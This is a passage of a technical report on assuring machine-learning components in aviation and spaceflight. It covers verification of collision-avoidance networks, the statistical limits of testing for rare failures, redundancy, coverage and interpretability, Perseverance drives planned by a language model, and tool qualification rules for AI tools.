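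Another NASA tool, Prophecy, starts from the trained network and looks for rules of the form "if this condition holds, the output will be that". It then tries to prove each rule with a solver. This helps when nobody knows in advance which properties to check, and a surprising rule could reveal that the network relies on the wrong feature. But a proved rule describes only what the network does, so an engineer must still judge whether that behaviour is safe.

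### A network with a table of its mistakes

Engineers working on ACAS Xu have a table with the right answer for every point on a grid of situations, which most projects lack. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), used such tables to build what they call a safety net. They ran each network at every grid point and stored the correct advice wherever the network was wrong. In flight, the software rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the stored list, the software uses the stored advice, and otherwise it runs the network.

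The combined system therefore agrees with the original table at every grid point, however poor the network is, although a worse network makes the list longer. The team trained and tested the network on all the data. The usual rule about keeping test data separate does not apply, because the network is compressing a known table rather than predicting unseen cases.

They tried this on simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance:

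| | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Share the networks got right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare the totals with the 4 gibibytes or more that they say the ACAS X table needs, and report large savings. But the simplified systems cover far fewer situations, so the trial demonstrates the guarantee much better than the memory saving. A plain list with one byte of advice per grid point would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one, less than either safety net as built (a mebibyte, MiB, is about 1.05 million bytes). The team estimates that tighter storage would cut the vertical system to about 20 MiB.

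It is unknown whether the saving would appear at full scale. The horizontal system assumes both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second, while the real standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points for each subsystem, compared with 53,792 in their version, and they expect it to need a much larger safety net.

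The guarantee also doesn't cover situations between grid points. The original table blends the scores of neighbouring points, whereas the safety net uses only the nearest one, so the two can give different advice between points. An earlier safety net, from 2021, avoided this by dividing the situations into 304,000 boxes and using verifiers to prove that the network's advice was acceptable throughout each box. Boxes without a proof went into the stored table. This guarantee is stronger, but it covers only fixed speeds and a single value of the time to conflict.

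### When nobody can write the property down

Formal verification is limited mainly by the need to state the property in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. "Advise a turn when an intruder is near" is easy to state because distance is one of the inputs. But nobody can specify in pixels what a runway looks like, so "report a runway when the image shows a runway" is hard to state. Faster verifiers do not solve this problem, and neither do safety nets, because nobody can list every possible image with its correct answer.

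Researchers usually prove robustness instead. They take an image with a known label and prove that the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This rules out some strange failures, but the proof doesn't cover the next image, and the permitted changes are tiny compared with the effects of haze, glare or a wet surface. In one competition benchmark, the best tools proved 93 of 100 claims that a network would still recognise an indoor object after the camera moved a distance on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. By comparison, an airliner on approach covers about 70 metres every second.

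The aircraft-taxiing benchmark comes closer to a useful property. It places a second network, which generates images, in front of the controller, the network that steers. The combined network takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the scene. The generator produces the camera image from these inputs, and the controller responds to it. Because the inputs are physical quantities again, engineers can state how the controller should steer from each position. Verifiers settled all 60 queries.

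These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. If it cannot produce a puddle across the centreline or another aircraft on the taxiway, the proofs do not cover those scenes. Engineers would need real photographs to find out how well the generator matches the world, which again raises the question of how much a limited number of tests can show.

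## How much testing can show about rare failures

A test without failures puts an upper limit on how often a system fails, and lowering that limit takes proportionally more testing. In aviation, a catastrophic failure condition may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No test programme can come near to showing a rate that low, for a neural network or any other system. Developers of conventional software have another way around this problem, but it is mostly unavailable for learned components.

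### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is *e*^(−λ*T*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, engineers need a test so long that a system failing at rate λ would have only a 5% chance of getting through it. For any confidence *C*, the time required is:

*T* = −ln(1 − *C*) / λ

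At 95% confidence, −ln(1 − *C*) is about 3, so the rule of thumb is three divided by the target rate:

| Target rate per hour | Failure class | Failure-free testing needed | With 100 units at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | Minor | 3,000 hours (125 days) | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁵ | Major | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous | 30 million hours (3,400 years) | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) | 3,400 years |

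One failure during the last of these tests would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If the developers then fixed the fault, they would have a different program and, strictly speaking, would have to restart the testing.

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made this case against testing conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

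The table suggests that direct testing is practical for major failure conditions but infeasible for more severe ones. The draft ED-324 standard also stops at level C, which usually corresponds to major failure conditions, though the stated reason is different.

### Two shortcuts

Even if developers fix every bug they find, testing a program until it reaches a very low failure rate can take far too long. Butler and Finelli projected the effect of further fixes using data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each fix cut the failure rate by a factor of about four, so the program would have needed 23 fixes to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Such a projection would be even less reliable for a neural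 network, because retraining can change every weight and bring back mistakes that an earlier version had stopped making.

The other shortcut is to simulate faster than real time. If 10,000 computers each ran a simulation at 1,000 times normal speed, they would complete three billion simulated hours in less than two weeks. This removes the shortage of test hours, but computing on this scale was not feasible in 1993, when Littlewood and Strigini published a paper on the same problem. Their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepts that fast computers have made very long tests feasible. It points out that the main doubts about such tests concern the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of judging whether each answer is right.

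For a network that reads camera images, the larger worry is that the simulator may omit conditions that make the network fail. Suppose a certain kind of glare occurs once in a million hours of real flight, the network always fails in it, and the simulator never reproduces it. The network could then run for three billion simulated hours without failing, even though its true failure rate would be 1,000 times the target.

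### How conventional software gets around the limit

For decades, regulators have approved flight software on the basis of its development process, without requiring three billion hours of testing. Littlewood and Strigini objected in 1993 that DO-178B, the standard of the time, accepted evidence that could not establish the very low failure probability required. Some people have since used the same argument to defend the practice, saying that developers should not have to demonstrate a failure probability when doing so is impossible.

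Littlewood and Strigini better explain the purpose of process evidence such as reviews, traceability and proofs. In their account, this evidence gives reason to believe that the software contains no dangerous faults at all, rather than measuring its failure rate. They call it evidence for the "probability of perfection". A program without faults never fails, however long it runs, so good evidence of perfection can support a claim that no feasible test could support.

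Developers can rarely make this argument for a neural network, because they know it makes mistakes. The runway network built by Valentin and colleagues had a median error of 1.9 pixels on its test images and a mean error of 4.4. The tolerance is around two pixels, so the error was near or above the tolerance on about half the images. Software that combines many images could remove some of these errors, but nobody could argue that the network itself is perfect. Its safety depends on how often it is wrong and by how much, so developers have to measure both.

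A solver can prove that a small collision-avoidance network never gives a certain kind of bad advice, though the proof covers only that property. For a network that interprets images, developers rely mostly on test results, so the statistical limit on what testing can show about rare failures is a more serious problem than it is for ordinary code.

### Redundant channels and shared mistakes

Redundancy seems to offer a way out, since engineers can test each part to a modest standard and multiply the results. Suppose a landing system has three channels, each with its own camera and network, and each fails once in 1,000 landings. A few thousand test landings per channel would support that figure. If the channels fail independently, all three fail on the same landing with probability:

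(10⁻³)³ = 10⁻⁹

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that affects all three, such as low sun on a wet runway. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The probability that all three fail together is then:

0.05 × 10⁻³ + (0.95 × 10⁻³)³ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

That is one failure in 20,000 landings, 50,000 times the rate if the channels failed independently. Almost all of these failures come from shared causes, so adding a fourth or fifth channel of the same kind would barely help. To keep the rate of failures from shared causes down to 10⁻⁹ per landing, the designers would have to ensure that no more than one channel failure in a million had a shared cause.

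Even channels that fail independently may not be enough. If the aircraft follows the majority, two channels that agree on a wrong position can mislead it. Any of three pairs could do this, so the risk is up to about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per landing even without common causes of failure.

Networks are likely to fail together because developers often train them on the same images, labelled with the same tool, and a runway that is hard to see is difficult for all of them to detect. Even programs written by separate teams fail on some of the same inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who obtained 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

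Testing can reveal a large common cause of failure. In the landing example, about 60,000 simulated landings would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one triple failure, if the simulator included the conditions that produce it. But seeing none would not prove that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli describe hypothetical software versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who then assumed independence would think the system more than 300 times safer than it is.

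Channels that work on different physical principles, such as a camera and a radar, should share fewer causes of failure, which is a sound reason to prefer them. But engineers have to judge how large the benefit is, because measuring it would again take an impractical amount of testing.

### Held-out images and generalisation bounds

A test on images held back from training can show how far a network's measured error rate is likely to be from its true one, provided the network is fixed before the test and the images are independent samples of the conditions it will meet. With 100,000 images, the true rate is at most 0.4 percentage points above the measured one, with 95% confidence. If the network gets every image right, the true rate is at most about three errors in 100,000, at the same confidence level.

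That is useful for choosing between networks, but aviation sets its targets per hour. A camera taking ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour. If one wrong answer could cause a crash, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would allow only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ errors per image. In a real system, a single bad frame would not usually cause a crash, but dangerous errors tend to persist over many frames, which are then not independent samples.

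Generalisation bounds try to do without held-out data. They are theorems that limit how much worse a network can do on new examples than on those it was trained on. One of the simplest applies when training selects one network from *N* possible ones, using *n* independent examples. With confidence 1 − δ, the gap between the two error rates is at most:

√[(ln *N* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*]

The bound on the gap grows with ln *N* because someone who tries enough networks will find one that fits the training data by luck. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. If each takes up 32 bits, there are 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, and ln *N* is about 288,000. With 100,000 training examples, the bound is 120 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. With a million examples, it is 38 points. The held-out test gives a much tighter bound because it evaluates one network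 that has already been chosen, so *N* is 1 and ln *N* is 0.

Researchers have derived much tighter bounds than this one. But without further assumptions, none can certify an error rate of one in a billion from fewer than about a billion examples, for the same reason that a short test cannot.

EASA and Daedalean discussed generalisation bounds in their joint work, and the agency's MLEAP project studied generalisation together with data completeness and robustness. These subjects belong together partly because a generalisation bound depends on the amount of data and the range of networks that training could have produced, and holds only if the examples come from the conditions of real use. Learning assurance tries to control all three, even where the bound is too loose to put in a certification file.

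The assumption about real conditions is the weakest. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, accepts that statistical guarantees exist but says their assumptions do not hold in practice. Its example is a network meant to distinguish bears from dogs that had learned to look for snow in the background. Testing it on held-out pictures from the same collection would not reveal the problem. Training also tends to favour common situations, because a mistake in a rare one barely affects the average error.

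### Extrapolating from a curve

Another proposal is to measure how close a network comes to failing and extrapolate from that to the probability of failure. Levy and Perl want regulators to set an acceptable failure probability and check networks against it with a tool called RoMA. The tool makes many small random changes to an input and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer after each change. It fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) to these scores, transforming them first if necessary. The area under the far end of the curve gives the probability that a random change will cause an error.

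On the small ACAS Xu networks, where another program can count the failures exactly, the estimates were within 1% of the true probabilities and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. The method is a practical way to compare networks and needs no access to their weights.

This method gives much weaker evidence about very rare failures. One in a billion corresponds to about six standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve, while a thousand samples will seldom include anything much beyond three. The curve's shape beyond the samples is an assumption, and a statistical check that the samples look normal mostly examines the middle. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a normal distribution. The method also tests small changes to known inputs, so it would not reveal a failure in a scene nobody had thought to include.

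### Counting the conditions tested

Engineers can at least find out which conditions they have tested, in case the danger lies in the others. In its guidance, EASA asks for test data that cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), but does not say how to show that they do. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to show it. Engineers combine related conditions, remove combinations that are impossible or harmless, and divide each remaining quantity into small ranges called bins. Coverage is complete when every remaining combination of bins contains at least one test.

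The team, at the German Aerospace Center, tried this on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five quantities describe an encounter:

| Quantity | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | ±1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | ±3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | ±3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
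| Time to closest approach | 0–60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | nine options | 9 | 1 |
| Combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

The team then removed encounters in which the aircraft could not get close enough to collide in the time left. In ten seconds, for example, an aircraft climbing at full rate covers about 530 feet, so one that starts 1,000 feet below the other cannot reach it. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 combinations.

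Stefani and colleagues checked how many of the relevant combinations appeared in 1.97 million data points from their earlier simulations. The data covered 2,001 combinations, or 2.62%. The low figure is no surprise, because they had not designed those simulations for coverage, but it shows that a large test set can leave most of the relevant combinations untested. The method also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new tests.

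Some of the reductions are questionable. Most of the decrease in combinations came from using a single bin for the previous advisory and another for the other aircraft's vertical speed, which the simulations held fixed. But one of the faults that Katz and colleagues found in an ACAS Xu network involved a particular previous advisory. Restoring both quantities could multiply the number of combinations by up to 288. Excluding cases where the aircraft are moving apart is also risky, because a faulty network could tell a descending pilot to climb into the aircraft above. Testing should include situations that are safe only if the advice is right.

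The team describes coverage as necessary but not sufficient. A test in a bin does not show that the network works throughout that bin. Coverage therefore provides no failure rate, but it makes a failure rate from other tests more believable by showing where those tests were.

### Looking inside the network

Knowing why a network succeeds would also help, because a network that finds runways by their edges and markings is more likely to succeed at a new airport than one that relies on the colours in a particular simulator.

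Valentin and colleagues looked for evidence of this kind in their landing network. The network divides each image into 256 patches and represents each patch as a list of 384 numbers. An algorithm found 512 recurring patterns in these lists, and a combination of eight patterns approximately reproduces any one list. The team called a pattern content if it appeared about equally often in all four image sources, since it probably reflected the runway, and style if it appeared mainly in one or two. In the examples they displayed, the content patterns matched features such as runway edges, threshold markings and the horizon.

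The last stage of the network, which calculates the positions of the runway corners, placed 81.7% of its weight on content. That is encouraging, but a comparison in the same study limits what it proves:

| | Network first trained on general images | Network trained only on runways |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on content | 81.7% | 79.8% |
| Median test error | 1.9 pixels | 3.2 pixels |
| Mean test error | 4.4 pixels | 7.4 pixels |

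The two networks relied on content to the same extent, within the uncertainty, yet one made much larger errors. A reviewer therefore cannot use the content score to judge which network is safer. The cutoff for content is also arbitrary, because the team labelled the more evenly distributed half of the patterns as content. If all four sources had clear skies, a pattern that depended on clear skies would count as content too.

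The team also built a monitor that checks an image for 34 of the patterns and rejects it if too few are present. Given one image with a runway and one without, it ranked them correctly 96% of the time. But the images without a runway were crops that left out all four runway corners, which is an easier test than using images of a runway half hidden by fog.

Interpretability cannot supply a failure rate either. Its best use at present is to detect when a network scores well for the wrong reasons. A network that relied mostly on style should be rejected however well it had tested, and interpretability would let the developers discover the problem before flying it.

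### Testing in stages

Spacecraft developers face a circular problem that Hobbs and colleagues call the "trust gap". Operators will not fly a system that has had too little testing, and it cannot get enough realistic testing until someone flies it. In their 2026 satellite project, they approached flight in stages, each with more real equipment:

| Stage | What was real | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
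| Simple simulation | Nothing but the network | Thousands |
| Processor in the loop | The spacecraft's processor | Ten |
| Hardware in the loop | The processor and attitude control electronics | Eight |
| Orbit | Everything | Flight test on one small satellite |

At every stage, the network's commands affected the simulated spacecraft, which determined what the network received next. Traditional tests often replay recorded data, which can show that software runs on the processor but not the effects of its decisions. The ten processor tests exposed an error in the pointing calculations and showed that the network was issuing commands too often for the spacecraft to settle between them.

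The later stages provide very weak statistical evidence. Ten tests without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 26%, with 95% confidence. These stages are useful because they check the simulator. If the simulated spacecraft behaves like the real one, the thousands of simulated runs become better evidence. After the flight, the team repeated it in each test setup from the same starting conditions, and the spacecraft's orientation usually agreed to within five degrees. The largest differences came while the spacecraft was settling after big turns.

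That supports using the simulator to test ordinary pointing by this satellite, but not its response to a broken reaction wheel or a faulty sensor, because the team had not yet tested such faults with the hardware. The researchers also used stress testing, in which a program searches for conditions that make the network fail. This can find a rare failure far sooner than random sampling, but it does not measure how often the failure would occur in service.

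### A fleet and a single spacecraft

Operators of driverless cars can gather far more operating experience than any spacecraft programme. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 300 million miles is ten million hours of driving. If a certain kind of failure never occurred in that time, its rate would be below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. This is still 300 times the aviation limit, but road fleets do not have to meet that limit. Their operators can compare them with human drivers, who crash often enough for a difference to be detectable. Fleets also encounter conditions that no test designer thought of, although operators have to rebuild part of the record for each new version of the software.

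A lander gets one attempt. Perseverance's successful landing, taken alone, rules out only success rates below 5%. The evidence has to come almost entirely from the ground, but the requirement is also much lower, since an uncrewed mission can accept a risk that an airline could not. The number of successful trials needed, with no failures, is ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*p*), where *p* is the required chance of success:

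| Required chance of success | Successful trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Any project can simulate 2,995 landings, so the difficulty for a single uncrewed mission is making them realistic. The trials count only if the simulated shadows, dust and boulders are close enough to those at the landing site, and engineers may not find out whether they are until the spacecraft arrives. Real flights also provide evidence only about similar conditions. Even if all 71 of Ingenuity's flights before its crash counted as successes, they would show only that its failure rate over similar ground was below about 4%.

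### Dividing the target between parts

The National Academies compare an error rate of 5%, which they call excellent on a well-known image-recognition test, with the 10⁻⁹ expected of critical systems. They consider the gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is loose, because the first figure is wrong labels per photograph and the second is dangerous failures per hour. Newer networks also make fewer mistakes, but the gap is too large for either point to change the conclusion.

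*Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a paper from AIAA, the American professional society for aerospace engineers, similarly names safety assurance as one of the two most critical gaps in aerospace autonomy, along with a shortage of trained people. It advises engineers to weigh the benefits of machine learning against the difficulty of verifying it.

The usual reply is that a network does not have to reach 10⁻⁹ by itself. According to the National Academies, designers choose its accuracy target by balancing the cost of collecting more data against the cost of dealing with errors elsewhere in the system. Suppose a network produces a dangerous output once in 100,000 hours, and a separate monitor misses one in 10,000 of those outputs. Together they fail at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Running a hundred units for four months could test whether the network meets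 its rate of one dangerous output in 100,000 hours.

The monitor's share is harder to test. To show that it misses no more than one dangerous output in 10,000, engineers would need to see it catch about 30,000 in a row. If the network produces one every 100,000 hours, that would take three billion hours, the same limit as before.

Instead of waiting for dangerous outputs to occur, engineers can create them artificially, as NASA did when it simulated runaway commands for the F-15. This works well for a network that steers, because its possible commands are known and limited. For a network that interprets images, the artificial errors must resemble the real ones, including those that occur when fog degrades both the network's camera and the monitor's sensor.

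A better option is to add a monitor simple enough that it could be free of faults. Littlewood and Strigini point to systems that pair a complex channel with a simple one like this. An assessor can then estimate the risk that both fail by multiplying the complex channel's failure rate by the probability that the simple one has any fault. With the same network, the assessor would have to be 99.99% sure that the monitor was perfect. Few could justify so much confidence, even for a short program with a mathematical proof, since the proof may rest on a wrong requirement. But the monitor is only a few pages of readable code, which engineers know how to check for faults.

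### Evidence that could settle the question

No test result will show that a network on its own meets the target for catastrophic failures. A more useful question is whether ground tests correctly predict a network's errors in service, and experience could answer it. The National Academies conclude that some assumptions behind these predictions, especially that training data vary in all the ways that matter, cannot be checked before deployment, but they can be checked once the network is in service.

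It makes most sense to start with networks whose failures would have only minor effects. Developers could publish an expected error rate for each operating condition before a network enters service, and airlines could record the errors that occur. Airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year. If 1% of these carried the same network and lasted two hours on average, they would provide 800,000 hours of experience annually, enough to check a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour in about five months. On flights with two different networks aboard, airlines could also measure how often both are wrong at once and use the result in place of the guessed 5% in the landing example.

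If the predictions held at new airports and in unusual weather, regulators would have good reason to trust the same methods for functions with more serious failure effects. If not, regulators could use the records to see which conditions the tests had missed. The records are useful only if someone collects and shares them, and the industry has a poor history of doing so. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that after two decades of critical software, the industry still had little hard evidence about which assurance practices work, including how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

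## Checking an AI tool's output instead of the tool

A system's failure rate matters less if someone checks every output before it is used. An engineer who confirms that a route or a page of code is correct does not need to know how often the tool that produced it makes mistakes. A neural network that detects runways in flight produces answers too quickly for a person to check, but when a language model is used on the ground, people and other programs have time to check its work. NASA has used a language model this way to plan a rover's route on Mars.

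### Two drives planned by a language model

On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove routes planned with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls them the first AI-planned drives on another world. Human planners normally study the terrain and choose waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up new instructions.

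Claude used images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera orbiting Mars, and maps of the ground's slope to identify bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features. It then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that JPL's engineers first gave the model data and experience from years of driving. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its draft, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which dates from an earlier Mars mission.

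The engineers ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. JPL says they did this to make sure the commands were compatible with the flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also predicted the rover's positions and any hazards on the route. The 500,000 figure is the number of variables checked, not the number of situations simulated.

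Engineers also reviewed the routes and, by Anthropic's account, made only minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level images showed the sand ripples on both sides more clearly than orbital images did, so the drivers divided that part of the route more finely than Claude had.

The accounts differ on how much people contributed. JPL reports that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners and created the route without their input. But Anthropic says that Claude had not seen the ground-level pictures, and NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that human drivers planned the first stretch of the second drive from the rover's own images. Claude probably planned from orbital data, while people planned the parts for which they had better pictures. This supports the review, because the reviewers had information that the model lacked.

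Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second. Its AutoNav software still chose the exact path between waypoints, and NASA's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows it comparing alternatives during the drive. AutoNav could pick routes only inside marked "keep-in zones". It is unclear from the published accounts whether Claude or the engineers drew these zones.

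The two drives make up about 1% of the 45.22 kilometres that Perseverance had covered by 11 October 2026. With 95% confidence, two successes in a row rule out only success rates below 22%, so the case for using Claude rests on the checks rather than its record. AI planning does not seem to have become routine. In October 2026, JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) still described waypoints as selected by planners on Earth, and Verma (2026) wrote in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* that the team was exploring the use of generative AI to guide AutoNav.

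### A hazard that several checks could miss

Loose sand is hard to recognise from pictures. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a slope named Summerland Trail that JPL's planners expected to be simple because it was only moderately steep and looked harmless. It gave the wheels very little grip, and many drives stopped early. A language model could make the same mistake from similar pictures. A human reviewer might well agree with it, and a simulation that assumed firm ground would not reveal the problem.

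AutoNav's terrain map has a similar limit, since it shows the shape of the ground but not how firm it is. The rover detects slipping separately, by comparing successive camera images to measure how far it has really moved, and it stops if it is slipping too much. This check does not depend on anyone having predicted the sand conditions correctly.

The method has worked 99.83% of the time, but 34 of its failures (42%) came on one 75-metre stretch of nearly featureless ground. To cross it, planners switched off the usual response to such failures for one drive and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. They had good reasons, including firm ground, but their decision shows that the rover's protection depends partly on settings that people choose for each drive. Letting the language model choose those settings too would remove some of the protection against its mistakes.

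### When a tool needs qualification

Civil aviation has long had rules for when engineers may trust a tool. Tool qualification means showing that a tool is dependable enough for developers to rely on its output without verifying it. The standard for this is DO-330, a companion to DO-178C. How much qualification a tool needs depends on whether it could introduce an error into the flight software or only miss one, and on how serious the consequences could be. Pothon's *Dissimilar tools* explains that a tool needs no qualification if developers verify its output as DO-178C describes.

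Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into instructions for the processor, are a familiar example. A faulty compiler could put an error into the aircraft, but developers normally test the compiled program, so they do not need to qualify the compiler.

For tools whose output nobody verifies, DO-178C sets five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest. Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, sets out how they relate to the design assurance level:

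| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error into the flight software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Miss an error, when developers use its result to justify skipping other work too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, with no other work skipped | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The gap between the first row and the others reflects the number of chances to catch a mistake. A code generator can create an error by itself, whereas a checking tool can only miss one the programmer has already made, and another check may still find it.

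A language model would be very hard to qualify at the stricter levels. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the program verifier of that name, lists what DO-330 requires: a document stating what the tool should do and where its limits are, a plan for verifying it, a process for handling faults, and controls that keep developers on the qualified version. The first document is feasible for a program that turns each block of a diagram into a fixed piece of code. For a model that accepts any request in English, writing it would raise the same problem as writing the requirements for a runway network.

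The tools used to build a tool can also need qualification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software (FAS) confirms that this applies at TQL-1 to TQL-4 when nobody verifies those tools' output. For a language model, the rule could apply to the software that filtered its training data and scored its answers, and an aircraft manufacturer would seldom control that software.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) notes that a company can reuse a qualified tool without new work only if the tool, its requirements and its setting are all unchanged. If the tool changes, an impact analysis determines how much of the old evidence still holds. Customers of a supplier that replaces its model every few months would have to repeat that analysis each time. In practice, a company that wants to use a current language model for certified software has to verify the model's output.

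### EASA's filter for AI tools

EASA applied similar reasoning to AI in its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific authorities. The agency wants a risk-based filter for AI tools used by approved organisations, which are companies that regulators have authorised to do work such as designing or maintaining aircraft. Tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without that check, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

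Verifying the output both "fully" and "independently" is difficult. A reviewer who reads one page in ten has not verified it fully. A second copy of the same model is not independent, and arguably neither is an engineer who reads the model's explanation before looking at the evidence. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

A few kinds of output meet the standard easily. Tan's example is the output of logic solvers. When a solver reports that no combination of values meets a set of conditions, it can also produce a certificate, a step-by-step record that a much smaller program can check. Mathematicians have proved some of these checking programs correct. The solver can then be very large, badly written or written by an AI, because a false certificate will fail the check.

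Most engineering work has no such certificate. A program can often check an output against a written specification. As Tan points out, this does not validate the specification itself, and doing that usually takes judgement.

### Requirements, code, routes and telemetry

Drafting requirements is one of the riskier uses of an AI tool. Developers write both the code and the tests from the requirements, so if a model leaves one out, the finished software can pass every test without meeting it. Reviewers find it easier to judge a written requirement than to notice a missing one. NASA's requirements tool FRET can expose contradictions between requirements, but leaving one out doesn't create a contradiction. A reviewer would have a better chance of finding the omission by looking for a requirement to match each hazard in the hazard assessment than by simply reading the draft.

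Much of the checking needed for flight code written by a language model already exists, because engineers can read the code, trace it to requirements and test it for structural coverage like any other code. Under SWE-146, the rule on automatically generated source code in NASA's software directive, project managers must plan how they will verify and validate the generating tool, and must put the generated code through the same standards and processes as handwritten code. They must also keep the tool, its input and its output under configuration control, which for a language model would mean recording the exact model and prompts.

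NASA's SWE-146 requires evidence about the tool even when engineers check its output, which is stricter than DO-330. NASA wrote it mainly for conventional code generators. A language model may give different code for the same request, so testing it on sample requests provides less evidence about the tool, and most of the assurance would have to come from checking the code.

That check is weaker if the same model also writes the tests. If a model misread "and" as "or" in the ground-spoiler rule, it might write code that deploys the spoilers in flight and a test that checks that they deploy. The test would pass, and the coverage report would show full coverage. Someone else should write the tests from the requirement, without seeing the code.

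Output checks are well suited to planning a rover drive because the route is short enough to review in full, engineers can simulate it, and the rover can stop if something goes wrong. A route for a crewed vehicle near a cliff would need stronger checks, even if the model and its task were much the same.

Checking outputs works poorly for telemetry review. If a model flags unusual spacecraft measurements, engineers can check every flag, but a dangerous mistake would be a fault that the model did not flag, and checking fully for missed faults means reading all the data again. Sampling helps little, because if ten of 100,000 unflagged records hide a fault, a random sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including one. A sensible project would keep its conventional alarms running and use the model to find extra problems. If it removed the alarms or the human reviewers because the model seemed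 good, it would be relying on the model to catch the faults they would have caught, and under EASA's filter the model would then need qualification.

### NASA's documents

NASA's engineers already use generative AI for some of this work. Kevin Murphy, the agency's acting chief AI officer, told TechTarget in *GenAI's role in a return trek to the moon and beyond* that the Artemis Moon programme uses it to search thousands of technical documents, requirements, simulations and telemetry streams. NASA is also developing AI tools to help with risk management and engineering compliance. Murphy said that when there is little margin for error, people have the final say and "AI cannot be held responsible for safety".

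NASA says AI helped write some pages of its assurance handbook, including the guidance on software requirements specifications and software test plans. An error in that guidance could spread to many projects, since engineers use the handbook to decide what their own documents should contain.

NASA suggests further uses for AI, such as proposing which requirements a project should tailor, drafting plans for independent verification and preparing checklists for reviews. Qualified engineering and assurance staff must review and approve the results. NASA also advises projects to make AI outputs cite the official text, record who reviewed them, and arrange independent assessment where AI affects requirements, verification or the analysis of test data.

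Citing the official text is useful because NASA's pages sometimes conflict, for example about who may select extra projects for independent verification. An AI assistant could fluently repeat the wrong version. A reviewer would catch the mistake by checking the directive, but probably not by judging whether the answer sounded right.

### Tired reviewers and shared mistakes

People are poor at checking work that is nearly always correct. Tan cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who found that both experts and beginners defer to automated advice, and that training alone does not prevent this. A 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Asking a language model to justify its route might therefore make people worse at reviewing it.

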